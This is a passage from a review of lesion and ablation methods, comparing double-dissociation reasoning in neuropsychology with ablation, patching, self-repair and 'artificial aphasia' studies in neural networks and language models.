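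That figure makes a single system seem a very poor explanation only if the patients were picked at random. The same simulation contains 126 pairs that form a double dissociation, and anyone who searched through all the lesions would find them. Similarly, Juola and Plunkett pointed out that most patients with head injuries have no interesting pattern of symptoms, and that the exceptional ones appear in journals. The relevant probability is the chance of finding at least one double dissociation in the whole search, which may be high. Interpretability researchers face the same problem if they ablate thousands of components and report the most selective ones without confirming the effects on new data.

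The relative numbers of the two dissociations are more informative than the existence of one pair. Plunkett and Bandelow suggested that a network with separate routes should show them in more equal numbers than 126 to 1. Experiments on healthy people also help. Shallice (1991) argued in *Precis of From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* that artefacts are probably not a critical problem, because conclusions from patients agree with the experimental findings in several areas, including reading and short-term memory.

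Chater and Davies differ mainly in emphasis. Chater denies that double dissociation is a reliable general principle for discovering the structure of the mind, but accepts that findings from patients can constrain theories if we judge each case on its merits. If we accept Davies's defence, the strength of a double dissociation as evidence varies with how likely a system without separate modules would be to produce the same result. That probability is largely guesswork for the human brain, but researchers can estimate it for a neural network by ablating many random sets of components of the same size and counting how often opposite dissociations appear.

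## Damage experiments on systems whose workings are known

Neuropsychologists can't directly check whether a double dissociation reflects two separate systems in the brain, but they can test the same inference on a system that someone has built. Researchers have damaged a memory circuit, a video-game processor and small neural networks, and compared the conclusions they would draw from the damage with how each system works. Interpretability researchers have recently begun to run similar tests on transformers.

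### A network with opposite reading problems

Brain damage can make abstract words such as "cost" harder to read than concrete words such as "coat", or the reverse. A patient known as CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. CAV did better than PW on abstract words and worse on concrete ones, so the two patients meet Shallice's cross-over condition. This pattern may suggest, but does not prove, that the brain has a separate system for each kind of word.

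In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced both patterns in a network that reads 40 words. The network came from Plaut and Shallice's *Deep Dyslexia* (1993). Its 32 letter units connect through 10 hidden units to 98 units for features of meaning, such as being hard. The meaning units also exchange activity with 10 "clean-up" units until the pattern stops changing. This is an attractor network, meaning that it draws similar patterns towards the same stable one. The clean-up units can therefore correct a meaning that is nearly right.

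Cutting connections from the letters to the hidden units mainly impaired abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete ones. Concrete words have more features of meaning in this network, which gives the clean-up units more information to use. The network therefore comes to rely more on the clean-up units for concrete words and more on the direct connections from the letters for abstract ones. When those direct connections are damaged, the clean-up units can often still produce the right meaning for a concrete word but not for an abstract one.

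Every word uses both sets of connections, but in different proportions, so the network has no separate system for either kind of word. The same reasoning applies to Chater's blistered athletes.

Even this difference between the two locations holds only on average. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that random damage to either pathway in Plaut's network could produce either deficit. Malharin and colleagues then tried a simpler network, in which 51 letter units connect directly to 113 meaning units and the meaning units connect to one another. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Cutting connections from the letter units usually impaired performance on abstract words more than on concrete words, but at every level of damage some copies showed the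 reverse. Cutting connections between meaning units almost always impaired performance on concrete words more.

Malharin and colleagues conclude that damage to a single set of connections can produce a double dissociation. Their standard was lenient, because they counted any copy that did worse on one kind of word, however small the gap. Random variation will produce some such copies, as it did in Juola and Plunkett's simulation.

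### Small-scale artefacts

In a small network, a single unit or connection can matter so much that removing it produces a dissociation by accident. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with 16 hidden units to copy strings of eight binary digits. If the first four digits were all 1 or all 0, it had to flip the last three. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the main rule and 32 were exceptions. Some kinds of damage had these effects:

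| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing another connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Rescaling all the weights together | 0.0% | 96.9% |

The two single connections show a clear cross-over, but Bullinaria and Chater point out that the crucial units and connections perform no identifiable function on their own. Someone who knew only about the cross-over might infer that one connection belongs to a system for exceptions and the other to a system for the rule. Even with twice as many hidden units as it needed, the network had too few to prevent this problem.

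Bullinaria later proposed a way to check whether a network is large enough. Each hidden unit contributes its activation multiplied by a weight to the total that an output unit receives. Its contribution ratio is:

contribution ratio = this unit's contribution / sum of all contributions

Suppose three hidden units contribute 6, −3 and 1. The total is 4, which switches the output on, and the first unit's ratio is 6 / 4 = 1.5. Removing that unit changes the total to −2 and switches the output off. If 100 units contribute 0.04 each instead, the total is still 4, but each unit's ratio is only 0.01. Removing 20 of them leaves a total of 3.2, and the output stays on.

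Bullinaria trained networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on the same task and compared 10,000 ratios of individual contributions to the totals they fed into. Many contributions in the smaller network were much larger than the total, but very few in the larger network were larger than the total. He suggests that avoiding small-scale artefacts may take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

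When Bullinaria and Chater enlarged their networks in work published in 1995, damage produced single dissociations instead of double ones. Regular items, which follow a common rule, survived damage better than irregular ones. Bullinaria attributes this to how networks learn. Training a reading network on "dint" also improves its reading of "tint", because the endings sound alike, whereas training it on "pint" worsens it. Regular words reinforce one another, so the network learns them sooner and gets them right by a wider margin, and more damage is needed to make it misread them.

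Some of Malharin and colleagues' results may also be artefacts of their network's small size. Each word switches on at most four letter units, one for each position, so a meaning unit gets its direct input through at most four connections, and losing one can make a large difference. The meaning units also receive input from many of their neighbours, and cutting those connections produced almost no exceptions to the usual pattern. Plaut's network is small too, with 10 hidden units and 10 clean-up units, but the average difference between its two pathways has an explanation that doesn't depend on size.

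Bullinaria doesn't regard that difference as a counterexample to his findings, which concerned networks that spread all their work evenly over many units. He sees only a dispute over the word "module". If we call Plaut's two locations modules, the double dissociation comes from damage to two modules, but if we reserve the term for parts that serve only one kind of word, it occurs without modules.

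### When common items survive damage

In 1993 Virginia Marchman reported a result that seemed to contradict Bullinaria's account more directly. In a network she had trained to produce past tenses, irregular verbs survived damage better than regular ones. But she had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often during training. Frequent items, like regular ones, get more of the training that suits them, so the network learns them sooner and loses them later as damage increases. Bullinaria reproduced her result by presenting irregular items 20 times as often, and argued that frequency caused it rather than regularity.

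He also found that the two effects can balance. When irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, light damage hurt regular items more and heavy damage hurt irregular items more. With one type of damage, this reversal would be only a resource artefact, but removing hidden units and removing connections degraded the two kinds of item at different rates. By choosing the right amount of each type of damage, Bullinaria obtained a full cross-over in a network with 100 hidden units and no separate modules.

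This required careful tuning, but Bullinaria points out that language has a similar balance. Rare irregular words tend to disappear or become regular, so most of the irregular words that survive are common. A difference in how much a model was trained on two tasks can look like a difference in which parts it uses for them. Anyone who compares the effect of an ablation on two tasks needs to know how often each task appeared in training and by what margin the model succeeded at each before the damage.

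### A memory circuit and a drawing network

Chater and Ganis studied a flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores a single bit in a computer's memory. It can perform two tasks on a stream of a's and b's. In repetition, it copies each letter as it arrives. In rehearsal, it keeps producing one letter and ignores any new ones. Chater and Ganis cut wires and damaged components one at a time. Five faults abolished only repetition, nine abolished only rehearsal, and 16 abolished both.

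The circuit has seven simple logic gates, not the repetition module, rehearsal module and shared switch that we might infer from these numbers. One group of gates lets new input through or blocks it, another holds the current letter in a loop, and both tasks use both groups. Even this accurate description would lead us to expect damage to either group to impair both tasks.

Damage can impair one task and spare another because the same gate can fail in different ways. In the five faults that spared rehearsal, for example, repetition stuck at b as soon as the first b arrived, as if the circuit could store a b but no longer clear it. Rehearsing a single letter doesn't require clearing it. Chater and Ganis found that different faults in a gate could have very different effects on the tasks even when they spoiled the same share of the gate's outputs. The effect of a lesion therefore depends on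 the kind of damage as well as its location and severity.

That circuit is tiny, but a misleading double dissociation can also arise in a large network. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, described a network that draws by repeatedly applying this formula:

next value = λ × current value × (1 − previous value)

If we plot each value against the one before, the points form a spiral when λ, the strength of the feedback, is below 2 and a loop when it is above 2. Suppose the network uses 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage that weakens the feedback by 5% lowers 2.05 to about 1.95, so the network can draw only spirals. It can draw only loops if the damage instead strengthens the feedback by 5%, which raises 1.95 to about 2.05.

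Ganis and Chater spread this calculation over large groups of units, so that no unit mattered much and every unit served both tasks equally. Adding units therefore doesn't rule out every misleading double dissociation. But this dissociation depends on two tasks that lie just on either side of a threshold. It also requires damage that removes more inhibitory than excitatory connections, which strengthens the feedback. Random damage to a large enough network would usually weaken the feedback, so the network would lose loops and keep spirals.

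### Single transistors in a games processor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and several other early computers. Engineers understand this chip completely. Jonas and Kording removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and tested whether the processor could still start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two.

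No transistor on the chip is specific to a game, because transistors make up general-purpose parts such as adders, which any program can use. If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, a neuroscientist might call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Presumably, Donkey Kong needs an operation during start-up that the other two games don't. Other programs may need the same operation, so Jonas and Kording warn that the apparent specialisation is unlikely to hold for other games.

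An obvious objection is that a brain has far more parallel connections than a processor, and that it evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. Jonas and Kording accept these differences, but reply that we have little reason to trust a method on the brain if it fails on a much simpler system that we understand. This reply is reasonable as long as the method fails for reasons that could also apply to the brain.

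Another objection is that starting a game is a poor test because it combines many operations. Jonas and Kording largely agree, and suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor performed the same mathematical operation at every step. Simpler tasks would also help with language models. An ablation that impairs performance on a long word problem could be affecting reading, arithmetic or memory for the question. Testing the model on simple sums narrows the possibilities.

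A critic could also say that single transistors are too small to be useful targets for lesions. Jonas and Kording allow that removing a larger piece, such as a whole graphics chip, might separate functions, but they deny that locating a function amounts to understanding it. They are right, but someone who only wants to know whether a system has modules could still learn a lot from lesions of the right size.

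The results are also less misleading when taken as a whole. Of the 1,945 transistors needed for at least one game, 80% were needed for all three, which correctly suggests that most of the processor is general-purpose. The mistake comes from picking out the transistors needed for only one game and naming them after it.

The processor depends on single parts to an extreme degree, since 44% of its transistors were each necessary for every game. Language models are usually much less fragile, but their size alone doesn't rule out small-scale artefacts. The agreement circuit in pythia-1b contains only 18 neurons, and some models have units with far larger activations than their neighbours. Researchers therefore need to check how much each ablated unit contributes to the later computation, even in a model with billions of weights.

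### Transformers with known circuits

The same approach can test the methods that interpretability researchers use to find circuits. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) first had to make realistic transformers with known circuits. They started with short programs, which a tool called Tracr can convert into a transformer's weights. Tracr's transformers are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so the researchers trained new transformers to perform the same computations in designated components.

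Eighty-five transformers were made from Tracr programs and one from a published circuit. During training, activations were swapped between inputs, as in activation patching. Swapping a component in the intended circuit had to change the output as it would in the original program. Swapping any other component had to leave the output unchanged, because otherwise the network could do part of the computation outside that circuit.

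They tested whether five methods could find the true circuit in each of 16 of these models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them and discards those with little effect, was one of the best. The simple form of attribution patching did poorly, as we might expect from a method that assumes a constant gradient. A version that takes gradients at several points between the two inputs did much better and was competitive with ACDC.

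Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, instead trained a second neural network to recognise which connections belong to a circuit. Its median score was 0.946 on 16 models not used in training. The score is roughly the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Existing methods were competitive on the same models.

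Even a score this high can leave many false positives, because circuits are sparse. Suppose that 20 of a model's 1,000 connections belong to the circuit. A method that picks out 90% of these and only 10% of the others will return 18 correct connections and 98 wrong ones. Researchers still have to choose between the possible circuits, usually by measuring their faithfulness.

The wrong circuit can score higher on faithfulness than the right one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of more connections. They measured how closely each circuit matched the full model's output probabilities, and then how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. They swapped some components of known circuits for others, so that the comparison did not depend on any search method.

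When they overwrote the rest of the model with activations from other prompts, the circuit rated more faithful behaved worse in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. When they used zeros instead, on a task that involves comparing years, this happened in 53.4% of pairs, and the circuit rated more faithful in those pairs scored about 26 percentage points lower on behaviour on average. The problem also affected circuits found by four automatic search methods. Even with activations from other prompts, between 13.2% and 24.4% of the comparisons on ordinary language models were wrong.

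Geng and colleagues argue that overwriting the rest of the model changes the circuit's inputs. A circuit may then score well because it tolerates the replacement values rather than because it does what the full model normally does. When they restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 selected errors disappeared. This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the problem, but it doesn't show that they cause 96% of all such errors.

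Their test of behaviour also overwrites the rest of the model with activations from other prompts. This may partly explain why scores based on the same kind of replacement agreed with the test better than scores based on zeros. But zeros did better than average activations on a task that involves choosing the right name, where comparisons with the published circuit went wrong 3.9% of the time with zeros and 33.9% with averages. As with the flip-flop, the kind of damage can change the conclusion, so researchers should check that their results hold under more than one kind of ablation.

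Removing one part at a time can also miss backups. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a system of 24 known components, including three pairs in which either member can do the job alone. Removing any one of these six has little effect, so each looks unimportant, but removing both members of a pair disables the function they share.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups in transformers by first removing a circuit's main attention heads and then measuring which other heads have become important. On the scale that Tan and colleagues used, this method identified the known backups with a score of about 0.94. As a control, the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss hurt the model's performance by a similar amount, and the score fell to 0.40, slightly below chance. The backups therefore become important when particular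 heads are missing, not whenever the model is similarly damaged.

It is uncertain how well results on purpose-built transformers apply to ordinary ones. *MIB* (2025) notes that the tasks are relatively simple because people have to design the circuits by hand. For the name-choosing task in an ordinary model, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that different methods and metrics recovered different incomplete sets of heads, and no combination recovered the whole published circuit. But the published circuit may itself be imperfect, and Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer.

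Each InterpBench model also performs only one task. The benchmark can therefore test whether a method finds the components that a task needs, but not whether it can distinguish components used for one task from those shared between tasks. A direct test would require a network that performs two tasks using circuits with a known overlap. Researchers could then compare the overlap a method finds with the true one.

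## What ablation shows in a language model

A stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied, so it often damages several neighbouring brain regions. An interpretability researcher chooses the site of an ablation, its size and the value that replaces the removed activity. The choice of value has no counterpart in a stroke, and it can change the result completely.

### Choosing a replacement value

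Suppose an attention head writes one number to the residual stream, 6 when the subject of the sentence is plural and 4 when it is singular. Both kinds of subject are equally common, so the average is 5. On a sentence with a plural subject, a researcher could replace the 6 in three ways:

| Replacement | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removes the plural signal and the average level |
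| Mean | 5 | Removes the plural signal and keeps the average level |
| Patched from a singular sentence | 4 | Puts a singular signal in place of the plural one |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the first two cases in general terms: zero ablation removes both a head's average output and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The average matters if later components rely on it. For example, a neuron that subtracts 3 from this number and is active whenever the result is positive would be active on every normal sentence. Zero ablation would switch it off and impair every ability that depends on it, including abilities unrelated to plurals.

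*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. The average can be abnormal too, since no sentence in the example produces a 5. A patched value is at least one that the head does produce. But Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that any ablation may create a combination of activations that no input could produce. Such combinations never occurred in training, so the model can behave erratically.

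Some researchers scramble a part instead of removing it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, gave experts in a mixture-of-experts model new random weights, because damaged brain tissue often stays active. Scrambling may imitate an injury better than removal does, but it is a worse way to find out what an expert does. The scrambled expert sends noise to later layers, which may do harm that the expert's absence would not.

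The choice of ablation method also affects which parts look important. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods identified important components well under patching but much less well under zero ablation.

In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of general breakdown. They set to zero the 1% of parameters in Qwen2.5-7B that mattered most across languages. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Random guessing among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens would have scored about 25 times better, so the lesion made the model confidently wrong as well as removing knowledge of language.

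Lesions of the same size, aimed at the parameters that mattered most for one language, did more selective damage, so the size of the lesion alone doesn't explain the collapse. The "core" parameters are clearly essential, but a model that has collapsed after losing them would fail any test posed in words, so its failures can't show what those parameters are for.

### Necessity, sufficiency and controls

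Ablation tests whether a part is necessary, and patching tests whether it is sufficient for a change in behaviour. Neither property implies the other. A computer's power supply is necessary for arithmetic but doesn't perform it. If two heads can each copy the right name to the end of a sentence, each is sufficient but not necessary.

Patching can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues, cited in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), found that patching a subspace can change a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway rather than the one the model normally uses.

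An ablation study therefore needs a control that removes random parts matched to the chosen ones in magnitude as well as number, as the outlier objection to the language localizer showed. It also needs to test other abilities and vary the amount of damage, because a single level can produce a resource artefact. If the damage increases in steps, a robust task that uses the same part should eventually fail too, but a task that doesn't use the part should survive even its complete removal.

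### Self-repair

Even with these controls, removing an important part may have little effect, because later layers can compensate during the same run. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport a person played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is removed and later layers can react.

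In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, although we would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input. When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues identified two causes. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more. For example, after they ablated layer 18, layer 20 took over part of its role. Late MLPs that normally reduce the leading token's logit also reduced it less once that token had less support. Chinchilla compensated in these ways even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused such backups.

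Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They measure it as follows:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, in which case the model did better without the head.

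Perhaps 30% of this effect comes from rescaling, not from other components taking over the head's role. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the rescaling step before the logits enlarges what is left. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and rescaling multiplies the rest by 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. If the factor were 1.05, the logit would rise to about 15.2.

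Zero ablation makes this problem worse. Rushing and Nanda examined one head on the tokens where it contributed most. Rescaling enlarged the rest of the stream on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with values from unrelated text, 99% when they used averages, and 100% when they used zeros. They recommend avoiding zeros or holding the rescaling factor fixed.

More recent work suggests that much apparent repair reflects a balance that already exists in the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studied a task in which a model has to choose the right name. Seven later heads followed the paper's rule for how components respond to an ablation, and all seven were counterweights, meaning that they push against the answer in the intact model. When an ablation weakens the push towards the answer, these heads push back less, which can look like repair even though they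 add no new push towards the answer.

True backups also exist, but ablating heads one at a time barely reveals them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that this simpler method scored only 0.60 (chance is 0.5) at identifying the eight known backups for this task in GPT-2 small.

Whether compensation violates subtractivity depends on what counts as reorganisation. No weights change, but other components contribute different amounts after the ablation, so the damaged model is not the intact model minus the ablated part's contribution. So we can't infer how much a part contributes from how much performance falls when we remove it.

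Wang and colleagues produced reorganisation in the full sense by retraining the undamaged experts in their model, which restored some of its language ability.

Self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring how important each component is. Rushing and Nanda note that repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so the most important ones should still stand out. Borderline components are more likely to end up in the wrong group.

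### Artificial aphasia

Several studies in 2026 gave damaged language models the tests clinicians use for aphasia. Most compare Broca's aphasia with Wernicke's aphasia. People with Broca's speak haltingly and with little grammar but understand relatively well, while people with Wernicke's speak fluently but often make little sense. If different lesions in a model produced these two patterns, the result would be something like a double dissociation between grammar and meaning.

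*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) compared OLMo, an ordinary transformer, with OLMoE, a similar model with 64 experts in each of 16 layers. The researchers trained copies of each model on patients' speech and noted which units contributed most to learning each type of aphasia. They then damaged between 0.5% and 2% of those units in the original models and tested them on text versions of items from the Western Aphasia Battery. On that battery, a score below 93.8 out of 100 counts as aphasia.

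Targeted damage lowered the score more than damage to the same number of random units. OLMo still answered "How are you today?" politely after random damage, but it replied "You are not an AI model" after Wernicke-targeted damage. In OLMo, the scores after Wernicke-targeted and Broca-targeted damage converged as the damage increased. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, Wernicke-targeted damage did more harm than Broca-targeted damage. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two functions are more separable in the mixture-of-experts model.

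The score isn't enough to support this conclusion by itself, because it combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. Models that lost different abilities, such as grammar or meaning, could get the same total, while lesions that impaired the same ability to different degrees would get different totals. The intact models also scored only 93.97 to 94.82, so even slight damage could push them below the cut-off for aphasia. The random units matched the targeted ones in number but not necessarily in magnitude. And the units that help a model learn to imitate Broca's aphasia aren't necessarily the ones that would cause it if removed.

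In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (May 2026), Roll, Kries and colleagues measured separate symptoms instead. They damaged five models of about a billion parameters each, one weight matrix at a time, by setting 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the matrix's weights to zero. Four of the seven kinds of matrix belong to the attention heads and three to the MLPs. The researchers collected 112,426 responses to 20 prompts and had another language model check each response for 21 symptoms.

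MLP lesions made the text vaguer, more formulaic and more likely to drift off topic than attention lesions did. Overall severity differed only slightly, with at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses after MLP lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. The contrast remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that changed the model's predictions by similar amounts, which is a better control than matching the number of weights.

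The contrast was modest, though, about as large across all 21 symptoms as the effect of moving from one level of damage to the next. A classifier that saw the symptoms from a single lesion in an unfamiliar model could tell attention from MLP damage with only 55% accuracy, against 50% by chance. The two symptoms that differed most clearly, unclear meaning and false starts, were both more common after MLP lesions. A double dissociation would also require a symptom that was clearly more common after attention lesions. The evidence shows that the two mechanisms contribute differently on average, but not that each has its own linguistic function.

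Roll and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on setting the weights to zero. Replacing the weights with their overall average gave similar results, but that average was so close to zero that the two lesions were almost identical. Replacing them with separate averages for each row or column changed the text more.

The damaged models did not closely resemble patients. Grammatical symptoms had an average rate of 18.5% in a sample of 6,000 human responses, five-sixths of them from people with aphasia, compared with 1.1% in the damaged models. Repetition, stock phrases and irrelevant remarks were more common in the models, at 32.3% compared with 15.1% in the human sample. However, most of this came from how the models wrote even without damage. On prompts that asked for a description or a story, the rate was 32.3% in intact models and 33.4% in damaged ones.

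In October, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* took the opposite approach and searched for lesions that would produce a chosen type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish types of aphasic speech from normal speech and from machine gibberish. They asked a model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and switched off attention heads until the classifier recognised the type they wanted. Then they restored every head that wasn't needed for the effect.

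The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. With 101 heads switched off, a Llama model began its story with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." Such aphasia-like answers seem to depend on a delicate balance rather than on the loss of one function. Restoring almost any single head made the effect disappear, which could suggest focal circuits, but the answer usually became gibberish rather than normal speech. Removing a random direction from the residual stream also ended the effect in at least 50 of the 54 cases.

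The results on new prompts are stronger evidence against separate circuits for the two types. The Broca and Wernicke lesions damaged language generally, but they produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to other prompts. A median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one. Heads that made an answer more Broca-like when switched off usually made it more Wernicke-like too, and the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.93. An extensive search had found lesions that fitted one answer, the risk that Juola and Plunkett's simulation illustrates.

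### Projecting a model's errors onto the brain

Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, used patients' brain scans to interpret a damaged model. They fitted regressions that predict the location of a patient's stroke from the kinds of error the patient makes, using data from 214 patients who named pictures and 184 who completed sentences. They then added noise to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model, layer by layer, and fed its errors into the same regressions to get a "predicted lesion" in the human brain.

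For each damaged version of the model, they compared the predicted lesion with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The prediction matched these patients' lesions better than those of random patients in 67.1% of versions for picture naming and 68.3% for sentence completion. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. Versions that made many errors of meaning had predicted lesions further towards the lower language pathway, which helps people process meaning, while errors of sound shifted the predicted lesions towards the upper pathway, which helps people process speech sounds.

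Fridriksson and colleagues warn that this last pattern may come from the patients rather than the model. The regressions were fitted to data from patients, in whom errors of meaning go with damage to the lower pathway, so they will assign such errors to that pathway whatever produces them, even a random generator of wrong words.

The same problem affects their main result. The researchers used a rule fitted to patients to predict a lesion from the model's errors, then compared it with the lesions of patients who made similar errors. If the rule works for patients at all, the predicted and actual lesions should tend to match even when the errors have nothing to do with how the model is organised. The researchers, some of whom have a financial interest in patents on the method, say that the method did not guarantee the match. Putting made-up error profiles through the same procedure would test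 this directly. If the lesions predicted from them matched patients' lesions equally well, the result would not be evidence about language models.

### Finding a part and changing it

Sternberg's test is whether we can change one part of a process without changing another. Developers care about a practical version, which is whether researchers who find where a model stores a fact can edit it there. Researchers often look for the location with causal tracing. They add noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model gets the fact wrong, then restore the original activations in one place at a time to see which restorations bring back the right answer.

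In 2023 Hase and colleagues found that the layer where causal tracing locates a fact doesn't predict which layer is best to edit, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* summarises. Tracing shows where information passes during a run, while an edit changes weights, and a change at another point on the route can alter the same answer. Similarly, a shop owner can correct the opening hours shown on a website by changing either the database or the page that displays them. Good localisation is therefore not enough to predict control, although the two sometimes coincide. In pythia-1b, for example, patching the agreement circuit was enough to make the model favour the wrong verb.

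The October aphasia study, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, offers a newer example of the gap. Besides switching off heads, the researchers tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the residual stream while the model writes. For each type of aphasia, Broca's and Wernicke's, the pattern was the average activation on transcripts from patients with that type minus the average on transcripts from healthy speakers. On prompts the researchers had not used to tune the method, their classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers, but in only 1 of 139 answers from the same models with heads switched off.

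The two patterns also had partly separate effects. Human experts judged 44 of 76 answers steered towards Broca's aphasia to be Broca-like and 9 to be Wernicke-like. Of 77 answers steered towards Wernicke's, they judged 13 to be Broca-like and 44 to be Wernicke-like. This comes fairly close to separate modifiability, even though the patterns point in similar directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.90. When the researchers subtracted the shared component, the remaining Wernicke pattern could still produce Wernicke-like answers by itself, according to the classifier. They could thus change the two kinds of speech somewhat independently without finding a separate set of heads for either.

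## Do language and reasoning use separate circuits? Two studies compared

If a language model has separate parts for language and reasoning, two grammar tasks should share more of the network with each other than either shares with a reasoning task. Two groups have tested this and reached conclusions that differ more than their measurements do. Hanna and colleagues, in a March 2026 paper in *Computational Linguistics*, found no unified language network. Later that year, Han and colleagues concluded that models are organized much like the human brain, with largely separate neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning.

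### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues started from the distinction that Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues draw between formal competence, the ability to produce well-formed language, and functional competence, the ability to get something done with it, which can take reasoning, knowledge of facts or keeping track of a situation. They chose five tasks of each kind:

| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
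|---|---|
| Agreement: "The keys on the cabinet" needs "are" | Names: Alice and Bob are in a shop and Alice hands over a bottle, so "Bob" receives it |
| Pronouns: "Maria said that" needs "she" | Boxes: recall which object is in Box F |
| Negative polarity: "The customer has" allows "never" but not "ever" | Colours: recall the colour of one of several objects |
| Categories: "Roses are a type of" needs "flower" | Years: a war that began in 1842 ended in 1843 or later |
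| Invented words: one "trult", two "trults" | Capitals: "France, whose capital," needs "Paris" |

The formal tasks all concern language itself, so "language tasks" is a clearer name for them. Arithmetic and logic, which many people call formal reasoning, count as functional tasks.

The researchers studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they used the version of attribution patching that takes gradients at several points, and found a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. The circuits were small, ranging from 0.71% of all connections for the agreement task to 3.00% for the colours task.

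To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number in at least one of them. For example, circuits of 100 and 120 connections that share 22 have an overlap of 22 / (100 + 120 − 22) = 0.11. The median overlap was 0.15 between language tasks, 0.11 between functional tasks, and 0.11 between the two groups. If models had a unified language network, the overlap would be high between language tasks and close to zero between language and functional tasks.

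A few related tasks did overlap a lot. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43. The tasks about names, boxes and colours, which all require keeping track of a situation, had an average overlap of 0.27. The researchers also grouped tasks by their patterns of overlap. The tasks on agreement, invented words and negative polarity came together, but the next task to join them was the one about years. The task about categories joined the three situation-tracking tasks.

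Circuit size affects this measure. Even if the colours circuit contained the whole agreement circuit, their overlap could be at most 0.71 / 3.00 = 0.24. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured what share of one circuit another contains. The share matters too because the functional tasks are in words, so their circuits might include a language circuit as their first stage. Functional circuits contained much of the small circuits for agreement and pronouns, but less of those for categories and negative polarity.

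They also tried two tasks with no language in them. One was solving sums such as "25 + 3 =", which they could test only in Llama 3, and the other was repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the language circuits by 0.09 on average, so the wording of the functional tasks can't explain all the overlap.

Every circuit included every MLP in the model, and most of the connections common to all tasks ran from one MLP to another, at all depths. Leaving out this shared MLP backbone lowered the median overlap only slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10.

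### Running one task on another task's circuit

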